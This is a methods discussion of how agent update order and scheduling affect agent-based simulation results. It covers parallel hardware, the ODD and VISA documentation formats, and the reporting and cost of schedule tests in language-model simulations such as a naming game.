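Mesa used to offer ready-made schedulers, but since version 3.0 modellers have built their own from short commands. Its tutorial compares fixed and shuffled orders in a model where 50 agents give each other money. Over 50 runs of each, the average Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, was 0.618 with the fixed order and 0.613 with shuffling. Runs within each version varied by about 0.04, so chance could easily explain the difference. The Gini coefficient also would not show an advantage for whoever acts first, because it doesn't depend on which agents are rich.

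### Why parallel hardware favours synchronous updating

A graphics processor can run thousands of agents at once, but only if none of them has to wait for another's result. Synchronous updating meets this condition because every agent reads the old states. Strict one-at-a-time updating doesn't meet it, and *Evaluation of Conflict Resolution Methods* notes that this kind of updating severely limits parallel processing.

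Running a simulation on parallel hardware doesn't by itself make its updates synchronous. *Winter 2026 Term Report* (Casteneda and Buckeye, 2026) describes test programs in which agents read and wrote the same copy of the states. Some agents read their neighbours' old values and others read the new ones, depending on how the processor scheduled them, so results changed from run to run. Keeping two copies, one for reading and one for writing, solved the problem. The report also recommends running a program several times with identical inputs and comparing the output files.

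Models in which agents compete for space, such as Sugarscape and Schelling's model, also need a tie-breaking rule when they run on parallel hardware. Richmond, Chisholm and colleagues (2023) added one in *FLAME GPU 2* and ran Sugarscape with up to 16 million agents. The rule is an additional assumption, so a timing test should include it.

Parallel execution can also change a study's conclusions. In *Which Trading Agent is Best?*, Rollins and Cliff (2020) ran well-known trading algorithms in a parallel market simulation and got a different ranking from the accepted one. When traders run in parallel, the time an algorithm takes to compute an order can affect when that order reaches the market.

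### Writing the schedule down

The ODD protocol (Overview, Design concepts, Details) is the standard format for describing agent-based models, and its third element covers scheduling. In *ODD Guidance and Checklists*, Grimm (2020) asks modellers to state which processes run in each step, in what order the agents carry them out, and whether changes to shared variables take effect immediately or only after all agents have acted. Grimm also asks for the reasons behind the order and warns that scheduling "can have very strong effects on model results".

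*ODD Updated* (Polhill, 2010) reports that a review of papers using the ODD protocol, a standard format for describing models, found many schedules too vague to replicate. The protocol's developers responded by recommending pseudo-code, a plain-language outline of the program's steps.

*VISA* (He, 2026) replaces much of the prose with tables that software can check. The schedule table lists every function in the model with one of four execution modes: synchronous, sequential (a fixed order, such as from richest to poorest), random-order (reshuffled each step) or asynchronous. "Asynchronous" here covers only agents that act at their own random times or in response to events, a narrower meaning than in most of the literature. VISA has no separate mode for partial synchrony, but a modeller could record it as synchronous with the condition that each agent acts with probability α. The software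 can detect a function that is missing from the schedule, but it can't check whether the chosen mode suits the system.

Reviews of existing models suggest that studies need to document how they activate agents. Comer found that publications often omit this. In *Communicating Sequential Agents*, McCabe (2016) examined the code in a popular model repository and found "widespread homogeneity" in how modellers activate agents. If most models use the same schedule, their agreement is weak evidence that a result doesn't depend on that schedule.

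### What language-model studies report

In *ODD+LLM*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) extend the ODD protocol to simulations with language models. They also review 28 published simulations and score each item from 0 (a reader would have to guess) to 2 (the paper and its linked materials give a clear answer).

Two items, on scheduling and on what carries over from one step to the next, averaged 1.73. The average was only 0.90 for two others, which covered how the study handled randomness on the model provider's side, and whether the program sent its calls one by one or concurrently and in what order. Papers therefore tend to describe the intended schedule much better than the conditions that determine whether the program followed it.

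One person did the scoring, so the figures are indicative. The 1.73 also averages two items, scheduling and carry-over. If every paper had scored 2 for carry-over, the average for scheduling alone would have been 1.46. A paper can also score high by describing its schedule without having tried another. ODD+LLM has an item on whether a study tested other prompt formats but no equivalent item for other schedules.

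Downes and colleagues also reran a published naming game, in which 24 agents repeatedly choose between the letters M and Q and earn points for matching their partner. In their baseline, the program drew one random pair at a time. In another version, it paired up all the agents in each round, so everyone played exactly once. The share of runs that settled on M rose from 0.35 to 0.55.

With 20 runs per version, that is a change from seven runs to eleven. The 95% intervals, 0.18 to 0.57 and 0.34 to 0.74, overlap considerably. If pairing made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 50, so pairing may have no effect or a large one.

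The test is also limited to comparing one turn on average with exactly one turn. The two players in a pair choose simultaneously in both versions, so the test doesn't show what would happen if one player saw the other's choice first. When the prompt addressed the model as a player instead of an outside observer, all 20 runs settled on M. This was the only change that had a clear effect at this sample size.

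### Keeping the cost down

Detecting a true change from 0.35 to 0.55 with 80% probability would take about 96 runs per version. Downes and colleagues report roughly 200 model calls per run, so two versions would take about 38,000 calls, more than the 32,000 they used for all eight versions of the game. A full sweep with a larger population is often impractical. The driver table, with 200 runs per row, would take 280 million updates, which is manageable for a simple rule but not if every update calls a language model.

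A study can reduce computation by starting with a few runs at widely spaced values of α and adding more only where the results differ. The two extremes aren't enough, since Grilo and Correia found a case where cooperation fell and then recovered between them. Smaller populations also take less computation, but they can give misleading results. The Game of Life's labyrinths, for example, looked stable only because the first grids were small.

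A cheaper model can help find schedules worth testing, though it may not be sensitive to the same changes as the main model. Downes and colleagues note that a change in prompt format moved cooperation by about 76 percentage points in one of Ye and colleagues' experiments, but by only about one point with DeepSeek-V3.

When agents can face only a limited number of situations, a researcher can measure the model's responses once and reuse them. In the naming game, an agent remembers up to five rounds, each with four possible combinations of choices, so there are 1,365 possible histories. Sampling each one 20 times takes 27,300 model calls. A simple program can then draw choices from this table and run any number of schedules with very little computation.

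Twenty samples give only a rough estimate for each history, so it makes sense to sample common histories more often and check the results against some full runs. When Downes and colleagues gave the model selected histories directly, its responses favoured M, but about two-thirds of the full baseline runs settled on Q. With only 20 runs, that difference could be due to chance.
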